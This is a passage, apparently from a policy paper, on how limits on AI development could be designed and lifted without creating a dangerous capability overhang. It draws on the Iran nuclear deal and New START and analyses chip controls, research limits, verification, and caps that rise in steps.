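
In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The main restrictions had different lengths:

| Years from the start of the deal | Restriction due to end |
|---|---|
| 10 | Cap of 5,060 first-generation centrifuges enriching uranium |
| 15 | Enrichment no higher than 3.67%, a stockpile of no more than 300 kg, and no enrichment at the underground Fordow site |
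| 20 | Monitoring of the manufacture of centrifuge parts |
| 25 | Monitoring of uranium from mines and mills |

Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in nature to about 90% in a weapon. Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough of this material for one bomb. It depends on how much enrichment work remains and on how fast the machines do it:

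breakout time = work needed / (number of machines × yearly work per machine)

Making enough enriched uranium for one bomb, starting from natural uranium, takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work. A first-generation centrifuge did about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them would have needed about 13 months. American officials gave a similar estimate of one year for the first decade of the deal, up from two or three months before it.

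The limits worked better together than separately. If Iran had replaced all 5,060 machines with newer ones that each did five units a year after the cap on machines ended, breakout time would have fallen to about 2.4 months. If it could also have started from a large stock of uranium at 3.67%, nearly three-quarters of the work would already have been done, and breakout time would have fallen to about three weeks.

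The deal's supporters knew this. President Obama told NPR in April 2015 that breakout time might shrink almost to zero in years 13 to 15. In 2016 the Associated Press reported on a confidential Iranian plan to install between 2,500 and 3,500 advanced centrifuges from year 11, which would have cut breakout time to about six months. The schedule did ease the limits in steps, but the later steps were large.

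In March 2015, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress that Iran could get the bomb by keeping the proposed nuclear deal, because it only had to wait until the limits ended. In the meantime, he argued, it would have the money from lifted sanctions and could go on developing better centrifuges, within limits. Supporters replied that a 15-year delay was itself a gain. They also argued that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would still bar Iran from building a bomb after the limits ended, and that other governments could make the same threats then as in 2015.

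The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, so we don't know what Iran would have done if the limits had expired on schedule. Iran kept to them for about another year, then broke them in steps. It passed the stockpile cap in July 2019, enriched uranium to 20% in January 2021 and reached 60% that April. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could make enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment sites in June 2025, some months before the ten-year limits would have ended.

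This sequence shows how quickly a country can rebuild when a deal collapses. It leaves open what Iran would have done in year 11 if the deal had survived and Iran still had sanctions relief to lose, and whether the other governments would have negotiated an extension. A collapse gives the restricted party a grievance, and Iran used its advances partly as a bargaining tool to win back sanctions relief.

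Of the nuclear cases, Iran's is closest to a halt that caps an activity while allowing research on better methods. Under the deal, Iran put more than 13,000 surplus centrifuges into sealed storage that inspectors could monitor, but its engineers kept learning about newer designs. The stored machines were an overhang that could be counted. The engineers' knowledge added to it, and nobody could take that knowledge back, a point Kokotajlo makes about algorithms. Inspectors kept visiting the enrichment sites and reported the rising enrichment levels, but this did not stop the build-up. Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021 and removed cameras in June 2022, so inspectors lost track of how many centrifuges it was making.

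### New START's known last day

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (those on long-range missiles and bombers). The two governments extended it in 2021, and from then on its last day, 5 February 2026, was public. This makes it the clearest example of a limit expiring on a known date, although Russia had already suspended its part in inspections and data exchange in February 2023.

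Both countries could deploy many more warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that the United States had about 3,700 warheads in February 2026 but had deployed only 1,770, and that most of the others were in storage for possible loading onto missiles and aircraft. The same team estimates that Russia could raise its deployed total by up to 60%. Adding warheads would take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines, and several years for all the land-based missiles.

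In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for another year. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, urged the Senate to support the idea because she thought Russia was better placed to add warheads quickly in a restart race. In testimony quoted in The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, she said an extra year would "buy extra time for preparation" against China without a rapid Russian buildup at the same time.

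Trump let New START lapse, calling it badly negotiated and saying Russia was grossly violating it. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) quotes these remarks with approval. Russia first declared itself free of the treaty's limits, but a week later its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said it would respect them as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but neither government published such a deal.

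The United States made preparations to deploy more nuclear weapons. Within weeks of the limits ending, the command in charge of its land-based missiles and bombers said that, if ordered, it could add warheads to the Minuteman III missiles, which carry one each, and make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable again (Kommersant, *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III*).

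Accounts of what the Navy did conflict. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy had begun loading more missiles onto some submarines. TRT World's *US considers expanding nuclear arsenal, resuming underground testing*, based on a New York Times report, described reopening the missile tubes closed under the treaty only as an option. The second account seems likelier. In October, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), by a serving naval officer, still listed 20 of each submarine's 24 tubes as working, the number left after the treaty's cuts. Late that month, *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) argued that the administration would be right to load more warheads, which suggests it had not yet done so on a large scale.

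Kristensen and colleagues estimated that Russia had about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads in March 2026. That total exceeds the old limit, but probably only because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, while the estimate includes the weapons stored at bomber bases. Russia's newest heavy missile, the Sarmat, was due in 2018 but had only its second known successful flight test in May 2026.

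By December 2026 no negotiations had begun. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Daryl Kimball calls the result useful but "woefully insufficient" in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still refuses limits until the United States and Russia cut their much larger arsenals.

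New START's expiry did not set off a rapid build-up in the first ten months, even though the date had been known for five years, the US and Russia both had warheads in storage, and Russia had stopped admitting inspectors. That counts against the idea that a known date is enough to start a race. But ten months is too short to see a build-up on land-based missiles, and experts cited in Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* estimated that each side could add hundreds of warheads within a couple of years.

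Countries probably showed restraint largely because extra warheads are worth little. A country that can already destroy its rival with 1,550 warheads has little to gain from being first to 2,000, and it can match its rival's increase later. A known end date for an AI halt would worry few people if AI companies saw the next model the same way, but they spend as if being first to it were worth much more.

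## Limiting chips and research so that less accumulates

One response to the overhang argument is to extend the halt to the inputs to AI development, so that developers have less to race with when it ends. Stopping the production of chips that can train frontier models would slow the growth of compute, and restricting research would slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. The table applies the growth rates from the earlier examples to a three-year halt.

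| What the halt covers | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic growth per year | Overhang after three years | Steps of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs only | 2.5× | 3× | about 420 | 2.6 |
| Largest runs and research | 2.5× | 1.5× | about 53 | 1.7 |
| Largest runs and training-capable chips | none | 3× | 27 | 1.4 |
| All three | none | 1.5× | 3.4 | 0.5 |

The last two rows are probably too high, because old chips wear out and researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. Even so, the jump falls to about half a step only if both chips and research are limited. That is roughly the jump that would follow a six-month halt on the largest runs.

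The proposed hardwired pause of October 2026 would act mainly on chips, while a draft treaty from 2025 would restrict research and require monitoring of chips without stopping their production.

### Why inference-only chips train poorly

Training repeats three steps millions of times. The chips run a batch of data through the model, work backward to calculate how each parameter contributed to the errors, and adjust every parameter slightly. Inference, or running a finished model, needs only the first step. A chip built only for inference can leave out the memory that holds intermediate results for the backward step, much of the hardware for high-precision arithmetic, and the very fast links that thousands of chips use to combine their results for each adjustment.

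Training and inference also strain a chip differently. *Cerebras*, an article on the chip company of that name, explains that training is mostly parallel arithmetic on huge batches. A model answering a question produces one word or part of a word at a time, so its speed depends on how fast the chip can fetch parameters from memory. But Cerebras's chips are very fast at inference and can also train models, so a rule for a halt would have to define permitted chips by what they cannot do rather than by what they do best.

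The start-up Taalas has gone furthest in this direction. It etches the parameters of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, permanently into the transistors of its HC1 chip. According to *Hardwired*, an article about the company, Taalas claims the chip runs that model 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, though no independent tester had published results. The HC1 can't train a new model because its parameters are fixed, and its only rewritable memory is a small amount for add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour. It is also a long way from running a frontier model, since Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion parameters and a model with a trillion would need about 125 chips at the same density.

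Few customers want a chip that can run only one model when a better model appears every few months. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, point out that a halt would remove this drawback, because the approved models would stay current for years.

### How the hardwired pause would work

Inference-only chips would take time to design and produce. Until there were enough, companies would keep serving customers on their existing chips, and inspectors would check that nobody used those chips for training. As the new chips arrived, they would replace the old ones. Holliday told Nautilus that designers could also restrict the new chips to models that had passed safety standards. The same limits would apply to AI systems trying to improve themselves, since they too would need chips capable of training.

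The plan depends on the chip supply chain having very few suppliers at several stages. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from few places. Fithian says China has come closest to making everything itself, but it can build only the second-best kind of printing machine and still buys other components abroad. The LessWrong forum post *we need a hardware moratorium now* argues for controlling manufacture because chip factories are harder to hide than data centres.

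A government determined to continue AI development openly could still build its own industry, though more slowly. The paper therefore studies a pause that both the United States and China want, provided that each can check on the other.

An article in Mint says the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient, because better methods let a cheat do more with the same hidden chips. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If someone hid 10,000 or 1,000 similar chips and could run them for equally long, better methods would eventually let them match the old frontier. The table shows how long that would take.

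| Algorithmic growth per year | 10,000 hidden chips | 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 2 years |

A step beyond the old frontier would take another tenfold improvement, which adds 5.7, 2.1 or 1 years to the figures in each row. At the recent rate of algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, a cheat would need four to six years to take that step. For the pause to last ten years against the larger hidden cluster, it would have to hold algorithmic progress to about 1.6-fold a year. That is close to the earlier estimates for a strict limit on research compute, so the pause could last a decade, but only if the chip shortage also slows research.

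Part of the phase-out might happen on its own as chips wear out. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life of AI chips in heavy use at one to three years, which is shorter than Epoch AI's figures suggest. If the shorter estimate is right, the old stock would be gone within three years, though customers might then lose capacity faster than factories could replace it. But chips in storage hardly wear, so a government that wanted to be ready for a restart could switch off part of its fleet and keep it. The rules would therefore have to require owners to destroy old chips, not just retire them.

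### Progress without training chips

Inference-only chips could still make AI systems more capable. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes two uses for a growing amount of inference compute. Developers can use it to run released models, which perform better when they work longer on each problem, or use it for training inside the lab.

The released models would probably keep improving in this way throughout a hardwired pause, as Belrose expects of any halt, so less of the progress would be delayed until the pause ended.

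Using inference output for training is a more serious loophole. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks are inference and can take most of the compute. A lab with many inference-only chips and a few hidden training chips could train more than the hidden chips alone would allow. Chips like the HC1 would largely close this loophole, because the attempts have to come from the newest version of the model and the chip can run only the original. Chips that run any model would leave it open unless the hardware checked that each model was on an approved list. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* makes a related criticism of American export controls, that they targeted training while inference was becoming central to progress.

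### The 2025 draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a halt until superintelligence can be developed safely, which they say might take decades. A count of past improvements by co-author Peter Barnett suggested that compute caps alone would hardly slow algorithmic progress, so the draft also restricts research. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and control it through an executive council.

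The main provisions are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are free.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Governments would find existing chips and track new ones from the factory.
- States would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Approved training runs could use only permitted methods.
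- Members would limit exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement, and could respond to violations with sanctions or, in the end, more forceful action.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice perhaps half of that. Sixteen of them would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but need four years to reach 10^24. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the approval rule, but its chips might well wear out before it finished a prohibited run.

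The training threshold does nothing to shrink the overhang. By Fithian's figures, GPT-6 Astra took several hundred times the permitted compute, even if its chips were no faster than H100s. Developers could match the model within the threshold after about six years if methods improved threefold a year, or after about 16 years if they improved 1.5-fold a year. The threshold therefore works for decades only if the research limits, which shrink the algorithmic part of the overhang, work too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise warns that limits on compute may not be enough and that authorities may have to restrict algorithmic progress.

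Tracking chips also leaves the physical overhang in place, since factories would keep producing them. Governments would know how many chips there are and where, which would help them lift the halt in an orderly way. But if the agreement collapsed, most of the world's AI chips would be at known sites, and the governments of the countries where they were located could take them over. Combining the two proposals would fix this weakness, with the hardwired pause limiting chips and the draft agreement limiting research.

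The draft sets no end date for the halt that rivals could prepare for. Its conditions for lifting the halt may include several years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and an AI project under global monitoring. If development resumed in one shared project, separate companies would have less reason to stockpile chips and research for a restart race.

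The AI Futures Project's Plan A would add chips, but the project does not reject this approach. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) lists both plans as examples of an international deal that the United States should try hard to negotiate.

### Slower supply, reserves and smaller research shares

Governments could also slow the growth of the chip supply without stopping it. If the world's stock grew 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, it would be 2.2 times as large after three years instead of 16 times. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the overhang would be about 59-fold instead of 420-fold. A quota would be possible for the same reason as a full stop, because only a few suppliers would have to be controlled. But prices would rise, and every company and country would argue about its share. A quota would also be harder to verify than a ban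 on a type of chip, because inspectors would have to count chips instead of checking whether there are any.

Another older idea is a government compute reserve. Governments would buy surplus chips during the halt, keep them off the market, and release them slowly afterwards, much as some hold oil for emergencies. This protects against a sudden rush by private developers, but does little about a race between governments, since a government that decided to race would already own the chips. The chips would also be expensive to hold, because performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so a chip loses about a third of its value each year to newer ones.

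Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable, without restricting chips. Auditors would verify how each company divides its compute. In one example, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, and most of the difference goes to serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they consider too little by itself. They want governments to use that year to adopt a more durable policy. The cap would not reduce what accumulates. If such a cap ended suddenly, the company in their example could more than triple its research compute as soon as it was willing to turn customers away.

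### Hidden chips and covert research

Fithian told Nautilus that AI chips leave long paper trails because they are expensive and businesses that hide them from the tax authorities lose valuable deductions. He also said that a violation on the scale of Astra's training would be very hard to disguise, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

The record of American export controls is less reassuring. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper that proposes tracking chips through mobile networks, describes the arrest of a Californian businessman on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he used false paperwork about the buyers to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. At the price in Scher and colleagues' draft, that sum would buy about 9,600 H100s, close to the size of the larger hidden cluster in the table above, though the comparison is rough because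 the servers also held cheaper gaming chips. Nvidia chips worth an estimated $1 billion reportedly reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. In the cases that *5G CATS* describes, a paper trail existed, but investigators took months or years to follow it.

Export controls may understate how well a halt could limit chips, because the buyers' own government has not wanted the controls to work. Under a joint halt, both governments would be looking for violations. Enforcement still depends on how much a government cares about it. In November 2026 the Trump administration restricted chip exports to overseas data centres that Chinese companies use, after reports that the Commerce Department had failed to stop the practice. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. A similar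 exemption in a halt would leave out a large stock of chips, many of which could train models.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that governments could put in place within about a year. Some confirm where a chip is, some confirm who is using it, and others look for forbidden uses. The paper is about American export rules, but Avellar and Grunewald think the methods could also help to monitor international agreements.

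Limiting chips also keeps a halt stable for longer. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes that two countries maintain a pause only while each has enough time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Growing compute shortens that time, so the countries must pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after 18.9 months, when the follower could catch up in less than about seven months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes any agreement unworkable from the start. All of these periods are much shorter than ten years. If the stock of training-capable chips stopped growing, this cause of instability would disappear, though better algorithms could also shorten the time to respond.

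Research is harder to monitor than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning the text going in and out of AI models for signs of forbidden work. Inspectors could do this only on the chips they monitor. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, they would need to monitor nearly every cluster in the world to be confident of catching it. A research group with a small hidden cluster could also keep finding better algorithms.

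Scher and colleagues rely partly on governments interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to contribute, few enough to make this feasible. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading labs, with access to messages and work logs. That would probably catch a large project in a known company, but it would do less against one researcher who has a good idea and writes it down for later. Such ideas would be available when the halt ends.

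### Lost services and the time needed to rebuild

Both proposals avoid much of the harm of stopping by letting people keep using existing AI. People would still go without better models for a decade or longer, along with whatever medical or scientific progress those models might have brought. Scher and colleagues would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Eichengreen and his co-authors suggest "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips in the open. They also warn that developers of the approved models could become monopolists, since no competitor could train a better one.

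A halt becomes much more disruptive if governments stop trusting the monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort in which states switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Existing AI services would stop too, and governments would be under much more pressure to end the halt early.

The hardwired pause also helps least if it ends early. The old chips stay in use until factories make enough replacements, so a collapse in the second year would leave developers with about as many training-capable chips as at the start. They would still have far fewer than if production had continued. After ten years, the old chips would be gone, and developers would have to wait for new ones.

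How long they waited would depend on which inference-only chips the factories had been making. Factories that print advanced chips could probably switch back to training designs fairly quickly, since they would have kept working throughout. Training chips also need stacks of fast memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's supply of both, but only 12% of its production of advanced processor chips, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). If the inference-only chips still used fast memory and advanced packaging, the plants that supply them would stay open. If they were like the HC1, which uses neither, many of those plants could close, and a restart might have to wait for new ones, which take years to build.

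The choice of chip therefore partly determines how fast a restart could be, but a slow restart has its own dangers. Factories would have spent the decade improving how they print chips, so the first new training chips would be far better than the last old ones, and whoever got them first could pull ahead quickly. Until those chips arrived, a developer with even a few thousand hidden chips, or access to a scientific preserve, might be the only one able to train anything large.

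## Lifting the limits in steps

Developers will want to use whatever chips and methods have accumulated by the end of a halt, but governments can influence how fast they do so. Under graduated relaxation, a cap replaces the halt, rises on a schedule, and ends once it no longer limits anyone.

### How long a rising cap has to last

Suppose the cap applies to the effective compute of a training run. How long it has to last depends on three numbers:

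- O is the overhang when relaxation begins.
- g is the factor by which the effective compute available to developers grows each year.
- r is the factor by which the cap rises each year.

After t years, the remaining overhang is O × (g / r)^t. The cap stops binding when that falls to 1, which takes

t = ln O / (ln r − ln g)

years. A three-year halt with strict limits on research would leave an overhang of about 53. If the research limits end when relaxation begins, g returns to 7.5, and the outcome depends on r:

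| Yearly rise in the cap | Steps of capability a year | Pace compared with the old trend | Years until the cap stops binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5× | 0.9 | the same | never |
| 10× | 1.0 | 1.1 times | about 14 |
| 20× | 1.3 | 1.5 times | about 4 |
| 50× | 1.7 | 1.9 times | about 2 |

A cap that rises 7.5-fold a year keeps every developer about two years behind where it would have been and leaves the whole 53-fold overhang available to anyone who breaks the rule. To end the cap, governments have to let developers go faster than the old trend for a while. Developers still make up the 1.7 steps that the halt held back, on top of ordinary progress, but over four or fourteen years instead of one or two. Without a cap, they might come out of the halt at two to three times the old pace, compared with 1.5 times under a cap that rises 20-fold a year.

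Governments could avoid going above the old trend by keeping the research limits while the cap rises. Algorithms would then improve only 1.5-fold a year, so g would be 3.75, and a cap rising 7.5-fold a year would stop binding after 5.7 years. However, researchers might hold back ideas until the research limits ended too.

If the halt had also stopped the production of training-capable chips, the overhang would be smaller, at 3.4, and a cap rising 20-fold a year would stop binding sooner, after about 15 months.

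In practice the cap would rise in steps. A twenty-fold increase per year works out to 4.5-fold every six months or 2.1-fold every three months. More frequent steps are smaller, but a developer could skip some. If it trained one model at a quarterly step and its next model four steps later, the new model would use 20 times the effective compute of the last one, with nothing tested in between. A careful rule would therefore also limit how far each developer may go beyond its own last tested model.

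A schedule can also be abandoned partway. After two years of raising the limit 20-fold a year, the remaining overhang would be about 7.5-fold, or one year of ordinary progress. The jump would be much smaller than the original one, though developers would be starting from more capable models.

### Why a cap on FLOP leaves algorithms free

Inspectors can estimate the FLOP in a training run from the number of chips and the time they ran. They cannot measure effective compute this way, because it also depends on the developer's methods. A cap on FLOP therefore controls only part of the effective compute in the formula.

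Of the 53-fold overhang, a factor of about 16 comes from more compute and 3.4 from better methods. Under a halt that limited capability, developers could use the 3.4-fold gain as soon as the halt ended, without exceeding the old FLOP record. If research had continued freely during the halt, the gain from methods would be 27-fold, or 1.4 steps of capability, and a FLOP cap would not spread it out.

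The rate at which methods improve also matters every year afterwards. Suppose a government wants effective compute to rise 20-fold a year and believes that methods improve threefold a year. It would let the FLOP cap rise 6.7-fold. If methods actually improved tenfold, effective compute would rise 67-fold, or 1.8 tenfold steps a year instead of 1.3. If they improved only 1.6-fold, it would rise about 11-fold. Regulators would find out how much methods had improved only after developers had trained the models.

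Regulators could test the new models after each step and make the next increase in the compute cap smaller if capability had risen too far. Or they could limit capability directly and let developers choose how to stay under the limit. Either way, they need a measure of capability that companies cannot easily manipulate, which is harder to get than a count of chips.

### What each step could control

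A government could also gradually loosen limits other than those on training size. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes four rules the US government could impose, and suggests starting with the simplest and moving to the more demanding ones as regulators learn. It appeared a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for pacing AI.

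The simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers. A little overhang would still accumulate, because companies could stockpile training data and engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

The next rule sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Companies could evade this by paying an outside firm to generate training data or by training on their customers' conversations, so the AI Futures Project would have them agree to do neither. Because it doubts that regulators could tell safety research from capability research, it would also make companies publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would then bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its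 competitors. The safety share would start at about 5% and rise to 25% once the arrangement seemed to work.

An alternative to minimum shares is a rule that companies may use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one. The rule would slow progress most when AI is greatly speeding up research, and hardly at all when it isn't, so people who doubt an intelligence explosion is coming would lose little by accepting it.

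The fourth rule limits risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit such as 1% a month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best rule if regulators carry it out well, but warns that companies would press assessors to understate the risk and that a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

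Amodei has proposed something close to the nine-month lag. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, though it could use the model for safety work immediately. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He prefers limits on capability to caps on compute. Regulators would block models above certain thresholds, which he doesn't specify, unless safety had improved to match.

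A waiting period matters more as progress speeds up. If a company normally takes a year over each generation of models, a 90-day wait is a quarter of the cycle. If AI researchers cut the cycle to one month, the same wait is three times the cycle. But the company could keep working with its older models, so the delay would be shorter than the waiting period.

The rules differ in how much of an overhang they hold back:

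| What the rule limits | Example | How governments could loosen it | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | A cap in FLOP | Raise the cap | Better methods |
| Share of compute for capability research | 5% | Raise the share | Growth in total compute |
| Age of models used in AI research | Nine months | Shorten the lag | Training size, work by people and older models |
| Use of a new model to build the next | Wait of 60 to 90 days | Shorten the wait | Training size, work by people and older models |
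| Assessed risk | 1% a month | Raise the limit, or let safer methods make room | Whatever assessors judge safe |

A limit on the share of compute that developers can spend on capability research would do little straight after a long halt. If a developer's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, after three years 5% of it equals 78% of everything the developer had when the halt began. If the developer used to spend half of its compute on capability research, a 5% limit would still leave it 1.6 times as much for that work as before. A share limit is better for slowing developers whose research is already under way than for releasing an overhang. A lag on the models used for research would slow the research that followed the first new run, but it would not stop that run from being 16 times as large as the old record.

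*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares these kinds of rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works, with each rule set to use up about a year of lead over a rival. Minimum shares for customers and safety lowered the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. A lag changed the probability by anywhere from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall, and a risk ceiling by anywhere from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall. In the main scenario, the lag had to be 21 months, far longer than nine months, to use up the year.

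Gan's results favour moving compute to safety early, which seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project's position. The project criticises fixed shares because most of the time they gain comes when capability is low. It would rather slow down late, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with safety research. The two positions differ mainly over how much more researchers can learn from stronger models. Gan's calculations also favour late delay if safety research becomes much more productive as capability or compute grows, or if the danger continues after the period he models.

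### Dates or safety evidence

A government could raise a cap at dates set in advance, or only when developers had shown that the next step was safe enough. With set dates, everyone knows how long the delay will last, but the cap could rise before the next step is safe. Requiring evidence limits that danger if the evidence is good, though the delay could then last for an unknown time.

In Gan's scenario, a risk ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes. The delay grows to 25 months if the research is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A rival that needs about a year to catch up would overtake the leader in both of the slower cases. If productivity is below 57% of what he assumes, no rule can satisfy both the risk ceiling and a 12-month limit on delay.

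The most prominent recent proposal would lift limits based on evidence. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on common limits and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a replacement for the systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, endorsed the idea, but Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a starting date (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

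Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Because perplexity depends on the finished model, it reflects gains from better methods that a FLOP count would miss. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones and does not propose that range as the limit.

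Perplexity has weaknesses as a common yardstick. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token and would make its models look closer to any limit. Scoring every developer's models per character on the same text would fix this. It would not account for later stages of training, which, as Exame notes, can make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity measured after pretraining. A developer could therefore make large advances while staying under the limit.

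Tests of current models are weak evidence about much stronger ones, so Belrose's case for small steps applies here too. If evidence were required before a 50-fold jump, researchers would have to predict the behaviour of a model unlike any they had studied.

### Learning first, then repeating the old path

The limits can be relaxed without turning the accumulated chips into faster progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* proposes a policy called learn-then-replay, which uses most of the chips for safety research. It relies on the fact, mentioned earlier, that a lab whose compute quadruples in a year can start a year late and still follow its original path with one-eighth of its compute instead of one-half.

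Gan works this out for the same 18-month scenario as the pause described earlier. The lab does the following:

1. For 12 months it puts all its compute into safety research, and capability stands still. This is 20 times the usual share for safety, but because of diminishing returns the lab learns only 2.7 times as fast.
2. It restarts capability research with 12.5% of its compute, and reaches every level of capability exactly 12 months later than it would have.
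3. It puts the other 87.5% into safety research until the end, in month 30.

The probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the lab's services over five years. Over the first two years they lose all of it, because the lab serves nobody until month 30. The five-year loss is only 13% because services would grow so fast that the later years make up most of the total.

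In the step formula, this is a cap that rises at the same rate as the old trend. The lab never makes up the lost year and uses the overhang for safety instead.

The 8% risk is for safety research that is 69% as productive as Gan's main assumption, the lowest productivity that keeps the monthly hazard under the ceiling in this version. At the full assumed productivity the risk would be 2%, but that assumption is based on judgment rather than measurement. The policy also depends on lessons from early models continuing to protect the lab against later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless along the way, safety research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes for the policy to work.

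Most of the benefit comes from the year of learning and from taking compute away from customers, and only a little from the extra chips. If compute did not grow at all, the lab would have to give capability research its usual half of the compute, and by Gan's formula the required productivity would rise from 69% to about 78%.

A company would struggle to carry out this version. Gan assumes that compute keeps quadrupling each year whatever the lab does, but labs pay for compute largely with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers. Thirty months without sales would probably stop the growth. In a version that loses fewer services, the lab learns for 7.5 months and then divides its compute among capability research (21%), safety research (40%) and customers (39%). This loses 4.1% of five-year services and leaves an 8% risk, but only if safety research is fully as productive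 as Gan assumes.

Any version also leaves labs with a great deal of compute that they could switch to capability research with a single decision. Auditors would have to check that the safety work was genuine, which is the problem that publication is meant to solve. After a three-year halt with compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a lab could repeat its old schedule with about 3% of its compute, and it would be strongly tempted to use more.

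### How biologists lifted their moratorium

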